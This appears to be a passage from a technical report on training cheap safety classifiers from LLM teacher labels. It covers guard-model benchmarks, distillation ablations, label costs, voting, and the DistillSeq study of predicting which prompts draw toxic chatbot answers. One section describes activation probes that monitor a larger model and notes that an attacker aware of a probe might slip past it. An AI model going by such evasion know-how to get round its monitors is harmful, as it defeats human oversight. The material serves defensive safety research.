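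*TRACE* runs all its classifiers on the same test, where the benefit of a larger training set depends on the type of text. On prompts, the 8-billion-parameter YuFeng-XGuard has an F1 of 88.3, only 1.9 points above WildGuard, although its training set is 32 times as large. Qwen3Guard-8B matches YuFeng-XGuard with less than half as much data. Octopus scores only 82.6, even though its training data came from S-Eval, which also supplied the test's harmful prompts. On reasoning traces, the notes that some models write before answering, YuFeng-XGuard scores 84.3, Qwen3Guard 75.7 and WildGuard 59.6.

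These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of training data, because the classifiers were built on different base models. YuFeng-XGuard, Qwen3Guard, PolyGuard and Octopus all started from Qwen models, and WildGuard from Mistral. The test may slightly favour the Qwen group, because a vote of three LLMs, one of them a Qwen model, decided most of the labels treated as correct.

*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a classifier whose users can change the definitions of harm when they run it, without retraining. This could reduce the number of new labels needed by a team whose policy changes often, though the classifier took 2.80 million examples to train.

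### A fully documented recipe

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues give the most complete account of training students on a teacher's labels. They took 75,112 prompts from fifteen public datasets that allow commercial use and another 22,332 from four with more restrictive licences. They did not choose the total of roughly 97,000 by testing smaller sets.

The gold set of 6,361 prompts has four parts. The standard test is 1,176 prompts from AILuminate, and 3,000 adversarial prompts are used to test unusual or deceptive wording. Another 1,585 were used for development. The remaining 600 are harmless, and many were chosen because they look harmful.

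The table shows the teacher, a smaller Llama Guard for comparison, and the six students. Macro-F1 here is the average F1 across seven categories of harm, so to score well a model must detect the harm and assign it to the right category. The researchers report recall for only three of the models.

| Model | Parameters | Macro-F1, standard | Macro-F1, adversarial | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
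| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 8B | 0.556 | 0.588 | 4.8% | 73.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1B | 0.545 | 0.598 | 11.5% | – |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5B | 0.503 | 0.568 | 3.8% | 70.8% |
| DistilBERT | 66M | 0.500 | 0.618 | 10.3% | 77.1% |
| MiniLM | 22M | 0.499 | 0.596 | 20.7% | – |
| BiLSTM | about 4M | 0.439 | 0.477 | 20.3% | – |
| TextCNN | about 4M | 0.451 | 0.502 | 20.8% | – |
| Word-frequency model | – | 0.529 | 0.533 | 25.2% | – |

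The word-frequency model has the highest macro-F1 of any student on the standard test, but it also flags a quarter of harmless prompts and wastes more of reviewers' time than any other student. The standard test contains only harmful prompts, so these false alarms do not lower the model's score.

DistilBERT catches more harmful prompts than its teacher but raises about twice as many false alarms. Its lead on adversarial prompts is within the margin of error, as is the Qwen student's advantage over the teacher in false alarms. A compressed version of the Qwen student needs about 128 milliseconds per prompt on a desktop processor, five times as long as DistilBERT. Its macro-F1 on the standard prompts is 0.467, compared with 0.503 for the uncompressed version.

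All the models do badly on harmful advice, with an F1 of about 0.20 on the full gold set. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues attribute this to the category's definition, because models of very different sizes all fail. But the students all learned from the same teacher, so they would probably have reproduced its errors even if the definition were clear. In either case, more labels from that teacher would be unlikely to help.

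### More prompts or better weighting

To find out which parts of the recipe mattered, the researchers retrained TextCNN, the cheapest neural student, and changed one thing at a time.

| Version | Prompts | Macro-F1, standard | False-positive rate | Recall | F1, self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 75,022 | 0.422 | 16.7% | 48.7% | 0.573 |
| With 22,332 more prompts | 97,354 | 0.427 | 19.3% | 50.0% | 0.645 |
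| Without label corrections | 75,112 | 0.443 | 17.3% | 47.8% | 0.623 |
| Without class weights | 75,022 | 0.251 | 9.0% | 26.0% | 0.196 |

The extra prompts raised macro-F1 by only 0.005, while removing the class weights lowered it by 0.171. Without the weights, the student labelled too many prompts safe, so its false alarms and recall both fell. The weights require no extra labels. Each category's weight is the square root of its ratio of negative to positive examples, capped at 12. With about 1,300 self-harm prompts among 97,000, each would count roughly 8.6 times.

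The result for the extra prompts is much less certain. Each version was trained once, with the same random seed, and TextCNN scored 0.451 in the main comparison but 0.422 here, a difference almost six times the supposed gain. The rise in the self-harm score could also be chance, because removing the label corrections, which mostly concern personal data, raised that score by 0.049.

Adding 30% more data should help only a little. On a power-law curve with an exponent of 0.25, it would cut the reducible error by about 6%. The additional prompts also came from different datasets, so the experiment changed the kind of text as well as the amount. It can't show whether 20,000 prompts would have been enough or whether a million would have produced a better student.

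### Monitors that reuse the model's own calculations

A separate classifier has to read each text from scratch, even though the model it protects has already processed it. Anthropic's researchers estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen inputs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested monitors that use the larger model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a prompt.

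The simplest monitor is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Averaging the activations over a long prompt can hide a short harmful passage, so the researchers also scored each token (a word or part of a word) and kept a running average:

average at token t = 0.5 × score at token t + 0.5 × average at token t − 1

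The prompt's score is the highest value. Another monitor retrains only the last layer of a copy of the model and reuses the calculations of the earlier layers.

The researchers focused on requests for help with biological weapons and measured recall at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. The running-average probe, which adds about 0.1% to the protected model's compute, did better than a separate classifier that uses 2% as much compute as that model and worse than one that uses 9%. Retraining one layer adds about 4% and worked slightly better than a separate classifier that uses 25%. The compute figures for the probe and the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the design of its models secret.

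A monitor that uses little compute can also filter prompts for a larger classifier. If a probe uses 0.1% of the protected model's compute and passes 5% of harmless prompts to a classifier as large as that model, the two together use about 5.1% of the model's compute. In the experiments, such combinations reduced the compute used for classification more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. However, the test attacks came from people who were trying to defeat other classifiers. An attacker who knew about the probe might find a way past it, and the prompt would then never reach the larger classifier.

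These savings are in running costs. Cunningham and colleagues did not test whether the monitors need fewer labels. They trained all the monitors and the separate classifiers on the same set of about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. This set was an early version of the training data that Sharma and colleagues generated with an LLM, so no teacher had to label existing texts.

A probe might learn from less data because it has far fewer parameters to set. By Angluin and Laird's formula, a probe with 4,096 weights would need about one 16,000th as many labels as a student with 66 million parameters. But that formula covers the worst case, so a buyer would still have to measure the probe's learning curve.

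When Cunningham and colleagues retrained only the last layers, the resulting monitors fitted prompts like those in the training set less well than fully trained classifiers with the same test performance. The researchers suggest that the larger underlying model helps such monitors handle unfamiliar prompts. A learning curve measured only on familiar prompts could therefore make these monitors look worse than they are.

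## What teacher labels cost, asked once or several times

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI charge for their models by the token. Tokens that a model writes cost more than tokens it reads, so the price of one teacher call is

price per call = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price.

In late 2026 a mid-priced teacher costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the rates that Anthropic's *Pricing* lists for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and that OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Sol. Suppose the teacher reads 1,000 tokens, including the safety policy and the text it judges, and answers in 10. The input costs $0.0020 and the output $0.0001, so the label costs $0.0021. If the teacher also writes 500 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, the label costs $0.0071. Google says its output price includes thinking tokens, so a buyer pays for the reasoning even when only the verdict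 is useful.

The table applies the same two calls to teachers at four price levels.

| Teacher | Input and output price per million tokens | 10,000 short verdicts | 10,000 verdicts with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 and $50 | $105 | $355 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 and $20 | $42 | $142 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol | $2 and $10 | $21 | $71 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 and $0.50 | $1.05 | $3.55 |

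Anthropic recommends Haiku, its cheapest model, for high-volume tasks such as classification. A buyer can compare it with a more expensive teacher on a gold set. By the noise formula, a label from a source with 10% random errors is worth about 1.8 labels from a source with 20%. If all errors were random, that improvement would not come close to justifying a teacher that cost 20 times as much. The better reason to pay more is that an expensive teacher may make fewer consistent errors, which extra labels don't correct.

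### Discounts for waiting and for repeated text

Labelling is rarely urgent, so most buyers can use discounts for slower service. Anthropic takes 50% off both input and output prices for requests sent as a batch, and the batch rates in OpenAI's *Pricing* are also half the standard ones. For several newer models, OpenAI takes 30% off background requests that may take up to two hours and 40% off those that may take up to eight. Some low prices are temporary. Google charges $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens for one of its models, but will double both prices on January 1, 2027.

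Caching saves money when the safety policy is long, because the provider stores the unchanging part of the prompt and charges less to read it again. With a policy of 5,000 tokens and a text of 100, a short verdict from Sonnet 5.5 costs $0.0103 without caching. Reading the policy from the cache costs 5% of the usual input price, which reduces the total to $0.0008, and the batch discount can halve that. The first call costs more, because storing the policy costs 1.25 times the input price for five minutes or twice the input price for an hour. Caching doesn't make reasoning cheaper. With 500 reasoning tokens, the same label costs $0.0153 without the cache and $0.0058 with it.

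Costs from older studies can be badly out of date. OpenAI still offers the June 2023 version of GPT-4, at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. The 1,000-token call with a short verdict costs 3.1 cents with that model, about 15 times as much as with GPT-6 Sol and 290 times as much as with GPT-6 Luna.

### What researchers have paid

Hakimi and colleagues paid $28 for GPT-5.2 to label 25,974 TikTok comments. They estimate that the job used 8.1 million input tokens and 2.1 million output tokens, or about 312 input and 81 output tokens per comment. Those tokens would cost about $22 at OpenAI's batch rates, so the token estimates were probably somewhat low. Output accounts for a fifth of the tokens but two thirds of the estimated cost, because the teacher wrote a one-sentence reason for each of its two answers per comment.

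| Labelling job | Labels | Reported cost | Cost per 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok comments, crowdworkers | 5,000 | $416 | $83 |
| TikTok comments, GPT-5.2 | 25,974 | $28 | $1.08 |
| TikTok comments, Qwen3.5 with reasoning | 25,838 | 26 GPU-hours, or about $73 | about $2.80 |
| TikTok comments, Qwen3.5 without reasoning | about 25,800 | 2.5 GPU-hours, or about $7 | about $0.27 |
| Cybersecurity tweets, Llama-3.3-70B | 11,451 | under $0.70 | under $0.07 |
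| Safety prompts, Llama Guard 3 8B | about 97,000 | 7.9 hours on a small graphics card | no price reported |

The cheapest labels in the table came from Kurniawan and colleagues. The $0.70 they spent also covered a test of three candidate teachers on 1,000 tweets. Llama-3.3-70B, the winner, cost 1.58 cents for 400 tweets, or about 25,000 labels per dollar. GPT-5.2's labels cost 27 times as much. Llama is a cheaper model, and it answered with a single digit and no reasons.

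Reasoning can make labels much more expensive, since Qwen3.5 took about ten times as long with it as without it on the same type of graphics card. The share of comments it labelled as hostile barely changed, at 30.6% with reasoning and 32.0% without. This is only a rough check, because two runs can flag the same number of comments and disagree about which ones.

Running a small teacher locally takes time but little money. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues fitted Llama Guard 3 onto a card with 8 GB of memory by storing its parameters at 4 bits each, and they cut prompts off at 512 tokens. Renting a much larger A100 card costs $2.79 an hour, the rate used for the Qwen3.5 figures in the table. Even at that rate, 7.9 hours of labelling would cost $22, or about 0.025 cents per label.

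A very large collection is too expensive to label in full. For *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) wanted to sort FineWeb-Edu, a huge collection of educational web pages, by school grade. They estimated that labelling all of it would cost about $46 million at Gemini Flash prices. Instead, they had an LLM label part of the collection and trained two students on those labels. They ran the cheaper student first, then ran the other, which cost 50 times as much per page, on only about 266 million pages.

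Training the student costs little by comparison. Hakimi and colleagues did 160 training runs on the full set of LLM labels, using 82.9 GPU-hours in total, or about 31 minutes per run. At the A100 rate, one run would cost about $1.45.

### How to count a human label

A single crowdworker judgement on the TikTok comments cost about 5.1 cents. The $416 bill covered 8,150 judgements on 5,000 comments, because between three and six people labelled each of the 1,200 gold comments. The usual figure of 8.3 cents comes from dividing the bill by the number of comments. At 5.1 cents each, the 3,800 training labels cost about $194, rather than the $316 that Hakimi and colleagues give, and a human judgement cost about 47 times as much as one from GPT-5.2, rather than 77 times.

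The gold set took 4,350 of those judgements and cost about $222, eight times as much as all of GPT-5.2's labels. When the teacher is this cheap, most of the labelling budget goes on checking the result. Buying fewer teacher labels would save very little, and a smaller gold set would make it harder to tell whether the student works.

### What the bills leave out

The $28 bill doesn't include designing the prompt. Hakimi and colleagues excluded design costs for both people and LLMs, and say the two costs were similar because both used the same guidelines. The bill also excludes a second run, in which GPT-5.2 labelled the whole pool again with the single-question prompt. A few hours of a researcher's time spent on a prompt can easily cost more than either run.

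Failed calls cost money too. Qwen3.5 reached its limit of 16,384 output tokens on each of 136 comments without producing a valid answer. Those calls wasted about 2.2 million tokens, which would cost $22 at $10 per million. GPT-5.2 returned a valid answer for every comment, but another teacher might refuse some harmful texts, leaving the training set without examples that the student particularly needs.

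Finding suitable texts can also add substantially to the cost. Filtering the TikTok comments for those about immigration cost $6.14, which added 22% to the GPT-5.2 bill. Rarer subjects cost more to find. If 1% of texts are harmful, collecting 1,000 harmful ones takes 100,000 verdicts, which would cost $210 with GPT-6 Sol or $10.50 with GPT-6 Luna.

Kurniawan and colleagues' figure of $0.70 excludes the two specialists' 4,000 judgements. At the crowdworkers' rate of 5.1 cents per judgement, these would cost $204, and cybersecurity specialists are likely to charge much more.

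Labels can go out of date when the policy changes, although the team can keep the texts. If a team revises its definition of harm three times a year, it may have to pay for the teacher's labels four times and correct the gold set each time. Asking the teacher separate questions can reduce this expense. In the TikTok study, if only the definition of hostility changed, the researchers could skip relabelling the comments that GPT-5.2 had marked as unrelated to immigration.

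### Three votes or three new texts

A buyer can spend three calls on one text and take the majority verdict, or spend them on three new texts. If the teacher is right with probability p on each call and its errors are independent, the majority of three is right with probability

3p² − 2p³.

For a teacher that is 80% accurate, this gives 89.6%. Five votes give 94.2%.

Under the noise formula, a label with a random error rate h is worth (1 − 2h)² of a clean label. One call to this teacher produces a label worth 0.36 of a clean one. Three votes raise that to 0.63 and five votes to 0.78. Tripling the calls therefore makes each label only 1.7 times as valuable, while spending the same money on labelling new texts triples the number of labels. If the texts are free, labelling new ones is the better choice.

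Texts aren't always free, however. If each text costs as much as c calls and the teacher votes k times on it, the cost of the equivalent of one clean label is

(c + k) / (1 − 2h)²,

where h is the error rate after voting. The table gives this cost in units of one call, for the teacher that is 80% accurate.

| Price of a text, in calls | One vote | Three votes | Five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
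| 1 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| 20 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 32.0 |

Labelling each text with three votes becomes cheaper than using one when a text costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a teacher call. Voting improves a better teacher's labels less, so at 90% accuracy the text would have to cost more than about 4.1 times as much as a call.

On TikTok, filtering cost about 0.2 of a GPT-5.2 call for each comment kept, so a single vote was the right choice. Texts are more expensive when the tested model has to write them. At $10 per million output tokens, a 500-token answer costs half a cent, as much as about 2.4 short verdicts from GPT-6 Sol, so three votes are slightly better than one. If the teacher reasons before each verdict, the same answer costs only as much as 0.7 of a verdict, and one vote is better. When an expert spends ten minutes writing each attack, a few extra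 votes add almost nothing to the cost, and a human label may be worth buying as well.

Caching can make repeats much cheaper than new texts. Suppose the 1,000-token prompt is all text to be judged, and the provider caches it after the first call. One short verdict from Sonnet 5.5 then costs 0.21 cents, and three on the same text cost about 0.30 cents. If errors were independent, three votes would be cheaper than one per clean-label equivalent, at 0.48 cents against 0.58, even if texts were free. With 500 tokens of reasoning per verdict, one vote is again the cheaper option, at 2.0 cents against 2.9.

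### How often a repeated answer changes

These calculations assume that the teacher is equally likely to mislabel any text and that its errors on repeated calls are independent. A teacher with 80% accuracy would then give different labels to 32% of texts when asked twice (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

In tests, judge models give contradictory verdicts less often. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports a rate of 14% at temperature 1. At temperature 0, each judge that Ayyagari tested flipped at most 9.7% of its verdicts on one benchmark.

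Judges may rarely contradict themselves because they are accurate or because they repeat the same mistakes. With two possible verdicts and independent errors, a judge that contradicts itself 14% of the time would be about 92% accurate. Two judges that accurate would have to agree with each other on at least 85% of texts, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* found only 76% agreement between different judges. If both figures come from counting matching verdicts on two-way questions, the errors can't be independent, and judges must be repeating some of their own mistakes.

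A vote can change a label only when the calls disagree. If two calls to the same teacher disagree on a share d of texts, three votes can raise its accuracy by at most d/2, and more votes can raise it by at most d. At 14% disagreement, the limit for three votes is 7 percentage points, and at 2% it is one point. A buyer can estimate d before paying for any votes. Asking GPT-6 Sol for two short verdicts on each of 500 texts costs about $2.

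The actual gain is usually well below this limit. A teacher that is always wrong on 10% of texts, wrong 30% of the time on another third, and always right on the rest would be 80% accurate and contradict itself on 14% of texts. Three votes would raise its accuracy to only 82.8%, five votes to 84.6%, and an unlimited number to 90%. If a text costs as much as five calls, three votes cost 18.6 units per clean-label equivalent, compared with 16.7 for one vote. Three votes would be worthwhile only if a text cost more than nine calls, and even this calculation treats the permanent errors as if they were random.

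Larsen's measurements suggest that majority voting would barely improve some safety labels. His judge rarely gave different labels to identical answers, so a vote could have changed at most 0.2% of the labels with one tested model and at most 6% with another.

When people do the labelling, voting also helps less than it would if their errors were independent. An expert relabelled 120 of the gold TikTok comments without seeing the crowdworkers' labels. The expert's label matched a typical crowdworker's 84.6% of the time and the majority's 88.3% of the time. If errors were independent, a majority of three such workers should match the expert about 93.6% of the time. The sample is small, with a margin of about six points either way, but the result suggests that crowdworkers also tend to make mistakes on the same comments. Of the expert's 14 disagreements with the majority, 11 were on comments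 that had divided the crowdworkers.

### Repeating the tested model's answers

Resending a prompt to the tested model measures how much its responses vary, but many of the repeats may add little. In Larsen's experiment, 72 to 82% of prompts received the same label on all 20 attempts. If a team sent 1,000 such prompts ten times each, at least 720 would probably get the same label every time, and about 6,500 of the 9,000 repeats would only confirm the first result. Each repeat costs about 0.7 cents if the tested model writes 500 tokens at $10 per million and GPT-6 Sol gives a short verdict, so those 6,500 repeats would cost about $46.

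The team could save most of that by stopping after three matching answers. But a prompt that draws harmful answers 10% of the time has a 73% chance of producing three harmless ones in a row. Early stopping therefore works for finding prompts that usually draw harmful answers, but finding prompts that rarely do requires the extra attempts.

### Errors that voting leaves in place

Qwen3.5's labels differed from the expert's on 29 of the 120 TikTok comments, and in 26 of those cases Qwen3.5 had labelled the comment hostile and the expert had not. Judging by the expert's notes, Qwen3.5 tended to treat vague comments as being about immigrants and to label support for stricter immigration policy as hostile. Further calls with the same prompt would probably repeat many of these mistakes. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that combining several answers might reduce the biases of a particular LLM, but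 they called each LLM only once per comment, at temperature zero.

A better prompt can correct consistent errors for less money than extra votes. When GPT-5.2 answered two questions instead of one, the share of comments it labelled hostile fell from 35% to 16% among personal insults and from 36% to 4% among comments that simply expressed rejection. Relabelling the whole pool with the new prompt cost $28. Adding two more votes to each old label would have cost about twice that, and those votes would have come from the prompt that caused the errors.

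### Probabilities from a single call

A teacher that gives a one-word verdict has already calculated how likely it was to give the other one. Before an LLM writes a token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The buyer can turn the probabilities of the two verdicts into a soft label:

soft label = P("harmful") / (P("harmful") + P("harmless")).

If the teacher answers without reasoning at temperature 1, the share of its votes for "harmful" approaches the probability it assigns to that label as the number of votes grows. Voting is an expensive way to estimate this probability. When it is 0.7, ten votes give an estimate with a standard error of 14 percentage points, while one call that returns the probabilities gives the exact value.

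Repeated calls are more informative when the teacher reasons before giving a verdict. That reasoning largely settles the answer, so the final probability is often close to 0 or 1. A single probability therefore can't show whether another call would reason differently and reach a different verdict.

Some hosted models return only text, but anyone who runs an open model can record its probabilities at almost no extra cost. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained their students only on Llama Guard 3's verdicts and hazard codes. Only 13 of the 25,997 unsafe labels in their commercially usable data had two codes, so the labels gave the students almost no information about prompts that fell between two categories. The teacher's probabilities might have provided that information.

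A probability reflects the teacher's confidence, which can be misplaced. A buyer can test the probabilities on gold examples by checking whether about 70% of those with a soft label near 0.7 are harmful.

### Extra calls for uncertain cases only

A vote of three usually needs only two calls, because the third can't change the result if the first two verdicts match. For an 80% accurate teacher with independent errors, stopping early reduces the average from 3 calls to 2.32 and produces exactly the same labels. Three votes per text are then a better use of the budget than one when a text costs more than about 0.8 of a call, compared with 1.7 without early stopping. A teacher whose first two verdicts differ on only 14% of texts needs an average of 2.14 calls, but voting also improves its labels less.

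Token probabilities can reduce the number of repeats further. If a tenth of the texts have a soft label between 0.2 and 0.8, two more calls for each of those texts add 20% to the bill, compared with 200% for two more calls on every text. The buyer can also send the uncertain texts to a better teacher. Short verdicts from GPT-6 Luna on 10,000 texts cost $1.05, and verdicts with reasoning from GPT-6 Sol on the least certain 1,000 cost another $7.10. Verdicts with reasoning from GPT-6 Sol on all 10,000 would cost $71.

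The weakness of both methods is that they request another label only when the teacher's confidence is low. If the teacher labels a veiled threat as harmless with high confidence, neither method checks the label. Sending a small random sample of the high-confidence cases to the better teacher would show how often this happens. Checking 300 texts this way costs about $2.

### A second teacher

Agreement between two different teachers is better evidence that a label is right than agreement between two calls to the same teacher, because different teachers are less likely to share a mistake. Suppose each teacher is 80% accurate and chooses between two labels. If two calls to the same teacher match 86% of the time, as in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, about 15% of the matching labels are wrong. If two different teachers match 76% of the time, about 11% are wrong. With independent errors it would be 6%,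 so different teachers still share many of their mistakes.

The TikTok labels contain errors of both kinds. For comments on welfare and economic competition, Qwen3.5's rate of hostile labels was 15.9 percentage points above the human rate, while GPT-5.2's was within a point of it. Comparing the two LLMs would have exposed much of Qwen3.5's error. For comments on border control, both LLMs exceeded the human rate by 45 to 63 points under every prompt and setting, so comparing them would have revealed little, because they mostly made the same mistake.

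Even a weaker model can correct some of a teacher's errors. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues had about 240 prompts from collections of harmful requests that Llama Guard 3 8B had marked safe. They gave these to the 1-billion-parameter version, which had done worse in their tests, and it supplied a harm category for about 140 of them. They used the original datasets' labels for another 11 and dropped the remaining 90. They already knew the prompts were harmful, so the second model didn't have to find the mistakes. In an ordinary collection, it would also mark some safe prompts as harmful.

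Adding a second label from a cheaper teacher would raise the cost of labelling by only 5%, because GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 cost a twentieth as much as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI also offers a free moderation model, but it uses OpenAI's categories, which may not match the buyer's policy.

Paying people to judge the texts on which two teachers disagree may cost more than the teachers' own labels. If two mid-priced teachers labelled 10,000 texts and disagreed on 24% of them, their labels would cost $42 in total, and one crowdworker judgement on each of the 2,400 disputed texts would cost about $122 at the TikTok rate. Dropping the disputed texts is free, but it removes many of the borderline cases that the student will also have to judge. A buyer with a small budget could keep the disputed texts in training with a soft label of 0.5 and reserve human judgements for the gold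 set.

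## A testing study that chose its training size by cost

DistillSeq, which Yang and colleagues presented at a software-testing conference in 2024, is an early attempt to choose a training set's size by adding up costs. Its student models predict which prompts will draw toxic answers from a chatbot, so testers can skip the others. The labels save money only if they cost less than the calls that testers avoid. The chatbots date from 2023 and prices have fallen since, but the calculation is still useful, partly because readers can learn from its mistakes.

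Yang and colleagues labelled a training prompt positive if more than six of GPT-3.5's ten answers to it were toxic. An answer counted as toxic if the toxicity detector Perspective API scored it above 0.7. They used 2,000 positive and 2,000 negative prompts for training and another 1,000 for testing. Training the four students, which were the small language models BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ERNIE, took about an hour on a consumer graphics card and cost roughly 35 cents.

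Nobody will be able to repeat this labelling exactly after 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API will shut down at the end of that year, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, describe it as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity automatically. A team that switches to another detector would have to relabel its gold set as well as its training prompts, because the two detectors may differ on which texts count as toxic.

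### Seven toxic answers out of ten

The table compares how often the rule and a single call each give a prompt a positive label, assuming the ten answers are independent.

| Share of answers that are toxic | Positive after one call | Positive after ten calls |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% |
| 60% | 60% | 38% |
| 70% | 70% | 65% |
| 80% | 80% | 88% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% |

This rule is stricter than a tester needs. When Yang and colleagues later used a student to filter prompts for GPT-3.5, 58.5% of the prompts that passed drew a toxic answer. A prompt that draws a toxic answer 60% of the time is slightly better than that average, yet the rule labels it negative in 62% of cases, which trains the student to reject it. A lower cut-off would have kept more of these prompts. A soft label of 0.6 for six toxic answers in ten would also have kept more, at no extra cost.

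Many of the ten calls are also unnecessary. A prompt's label is certain after seven toxic answers, or after four harmless ones, since it can then no longer reach seven toxic. Stopping at that point would give the same labels and, for 2,000 positive and 2,000 negative prompts, could reduce the calls from 40,000 to as few as 22,000.

### Agreement on new data

The students agreed with GPT-3.5's labels on 91.9% to 94.0% of the 1,000 test prompts. Yang and colleagues then tested students on 1,000 Wikipedia comments from a different dataset, using GPT-3.5 and three other chatbots. Agreement fell to between 52.1% and 71.8%.

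| Student | Similar prompts, GPT-3.5 | New data, GPT-3.5 | New data, GPT-4 | New data, Vicuna-13B | New data, Llama-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.9% | 66.5% | 57.6% | 61.9% | 63.5% |
| RoBERTa | 93.6% | 69.7% | 63.0% | 68.5% | 62.3% |
| DeBERTa | 94.0% | 68.5% | 64.8% | 65.1% | 68.2% |
| ERNIE | 92.9% | 71.8% | 59.3% | 55.1% | 52.1% |
| Lowest score before training | 44.2% | 17.3% | 13.4% | 14.4% | 16.8% |

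The last row suggests that the new data were very lopsided. An untrained student's verdicts should be unrelated to the labels, and if they are, agreement as low as 13.4% with GPT-4's labels means that one label covers at least 86.6% of the comments. Always giving that label would then score at least 86.6%, well above the best trained student's 64.8%. The same reasoning holds for the other three chatbots. Yang and colleagues do not report how many of the comments drew toxic answers, so the low agreement could instead come from an error in the table or an untrained student that happened to be consistently wrong.

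The students did, however, help choose prompts, which a classifier that always gives the same verdict cannot do. Averaged over the study's two main sources of test prompts, 21.4% of prompts drew toxic answers from GPT-4 before filtering and 50.7% did after. This is a better measure than agreement for a tester who wants to save calls.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the students may have overfitted their training data, and that GPT-3.5's random variation made its responses hard to predict. Agreement was also only about 70% in their learning-curve experiment, which used test and training prompts from the same dataset, so unfamiliar text can't be the whole explanation. They labelled those test prompts directly from GPT-3.5's responses, to imitate a real test. If a typical prompt draws toxic responses either 30% or 70% of the time, even a student that predicted every prompt's exact probability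 would match single responses only 70% of the time.

### How the study arrived at 4,000 labels

To measure the learning curve, Yang and colleagues trained students on 0 to 10,000 prompts, in steps of 2,000. The first 2,000 labels raised average agreement by 28.28 percentage points, or about 1.4 points per 100 labels. The last 2,000 raised it by only 1.55 points, or about 0.08 per 100. A single score near 70% on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the last gain could be partly due to chance.

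They then asked which training set would make it cheapest to find 10,000 prompts that draw toxic answers, counting the cost of labelling, training and the calls needed to find the prompts.

| Training labels | Total cost in the paper | Cost of labels and training | Implied cost per case found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $91.00 | $16.35 | 0.75 cents |
| 4,000 | $82.35 | $32.35 | 0.50 cents |
| 6,000 | $92.80 | $48.35 | 0.44 cents |

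Yang and colleagues give a cost breakdown only for 4,000 labels. The other two rows assume the same price per label and the same 35 cents for training. These figures and the recalculations that follow are calculated from the paper's numbers and do not appear in the paper.

Going from 2,000 to 4,000 labels costs $16 and saves about a quarter of a cent per case found, so the larger set is cheaper if the team wants more than about 6,500 cases. Going from 4,000 to 6,000 costs another $16 but saves only about 0.06 cents per case, so it is cheaper only above roughly 30,000 cases. For totals between about 6,500 and 30,000 cases, 4,000 labels is the cheapest of the three sizes. Yang and colleagues advise testers to adjust the number of labels to the size of their test.

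### Inconsistent prices

The paper puts the cost of 2,000 labels at about $8, but it also gives $32 for 4,000 labels, which implies $16 for 2,000. It uses both the $8 and the $16 when it compares costs per percentage point. The reported $0.28 per point for the first 2,000 labels is $8 divided by 28.28 points, and the reported $10.32 for the last 2,000 is $16 divided by 1.55 points. This makes the last points look 37 times as expensive as the first, when at a single price per label they would be 18 times as expensive.

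An earlier calculation in the paper uses GPT-4's 2023 prices, at which a call costs 1.2 cents. At that price, 2,000 labels would cost $24, which is a third estimate for the same job.

At $16 for 2,000 labels, each call costs 0.8 cents. If every call costs that much, the totals for 10,000 cases can't be right, because they allow only 0.5 cents to find each harmful case with the 4,000-label student, and finding one takes at least one call. A price of 0.4 cents per call is possible, but then 80% of the filtered prompts would have to draw toxic answers, compared with the 58.5% that Yang and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5.

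The mistake makes the bill too high, but the study's choice of 4,000 labels is still the cheapest for 10,000 cases. At 0.4 cents for every call, the totals are $83 for 2,000 labels, $66 for 4,000 and $69 for 6,000, and both break-even points are halved.

### Ten calls per label

Counting all ten calls does change that choice. The table gives the two break-even points for each price, keeping the paper's costs per case.

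| Cost of 2,000 labels | 2,000 labels are cheapest below | 6,000 labels are cheapest above |
|---|---|---|
| $16, one call each | about 6,500 cases | about 29,000 cases |
| $8, one call each | about 3,200 cases | about 14,000 cases |
| $160, ten calls each | about 65,000 cases | about 290,000 cases |
| $80, ten calls each | about 32,000 cases | about 140,000 cases |

At 0.4 cents per call and ten calls per label, finding 10,000 cases would cost $155 with 2,000 training labels, $210 with 4,000 and $285 with 6,000. The smallest training set is now the cheapest. An even smaller one might cost less, but the paper reports no results between 0 and 2,000 labels.

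The team could also skip the student. When Yang and colleagues sent their prompts to GPT-3.5 unfiltered, 31.5% produced toxic answers. At that rate, 10,000 cases take about 31,700 calls and cost $127, less than any of the three options with ten-call labels. With one call per label, 4,000 labels would still be worth buying, because the total would be about $85 even at the measured success rate of 58.5%.

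One call per label may still not be the better choice, because single-call labels are noisier and a student trained on them might choose worse prompts. Yang and colleagues did not test this, which would require training one student on 4,000 prompts labelled ten times and another on 40,000 labelled once, then comparing how many toxic answers each finds.

### Prompts discarded to balance the classes

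Both calculations leave out the prompts that were labelled but not used for training. If only one candidate in ten meets the rule, the researchers had to label about 20,000 candidates to find 2,000 positive examples, and a balanced training set would use only 2,000 of the 18,000 negative ones. The paper does not report how many candidates they labelled.

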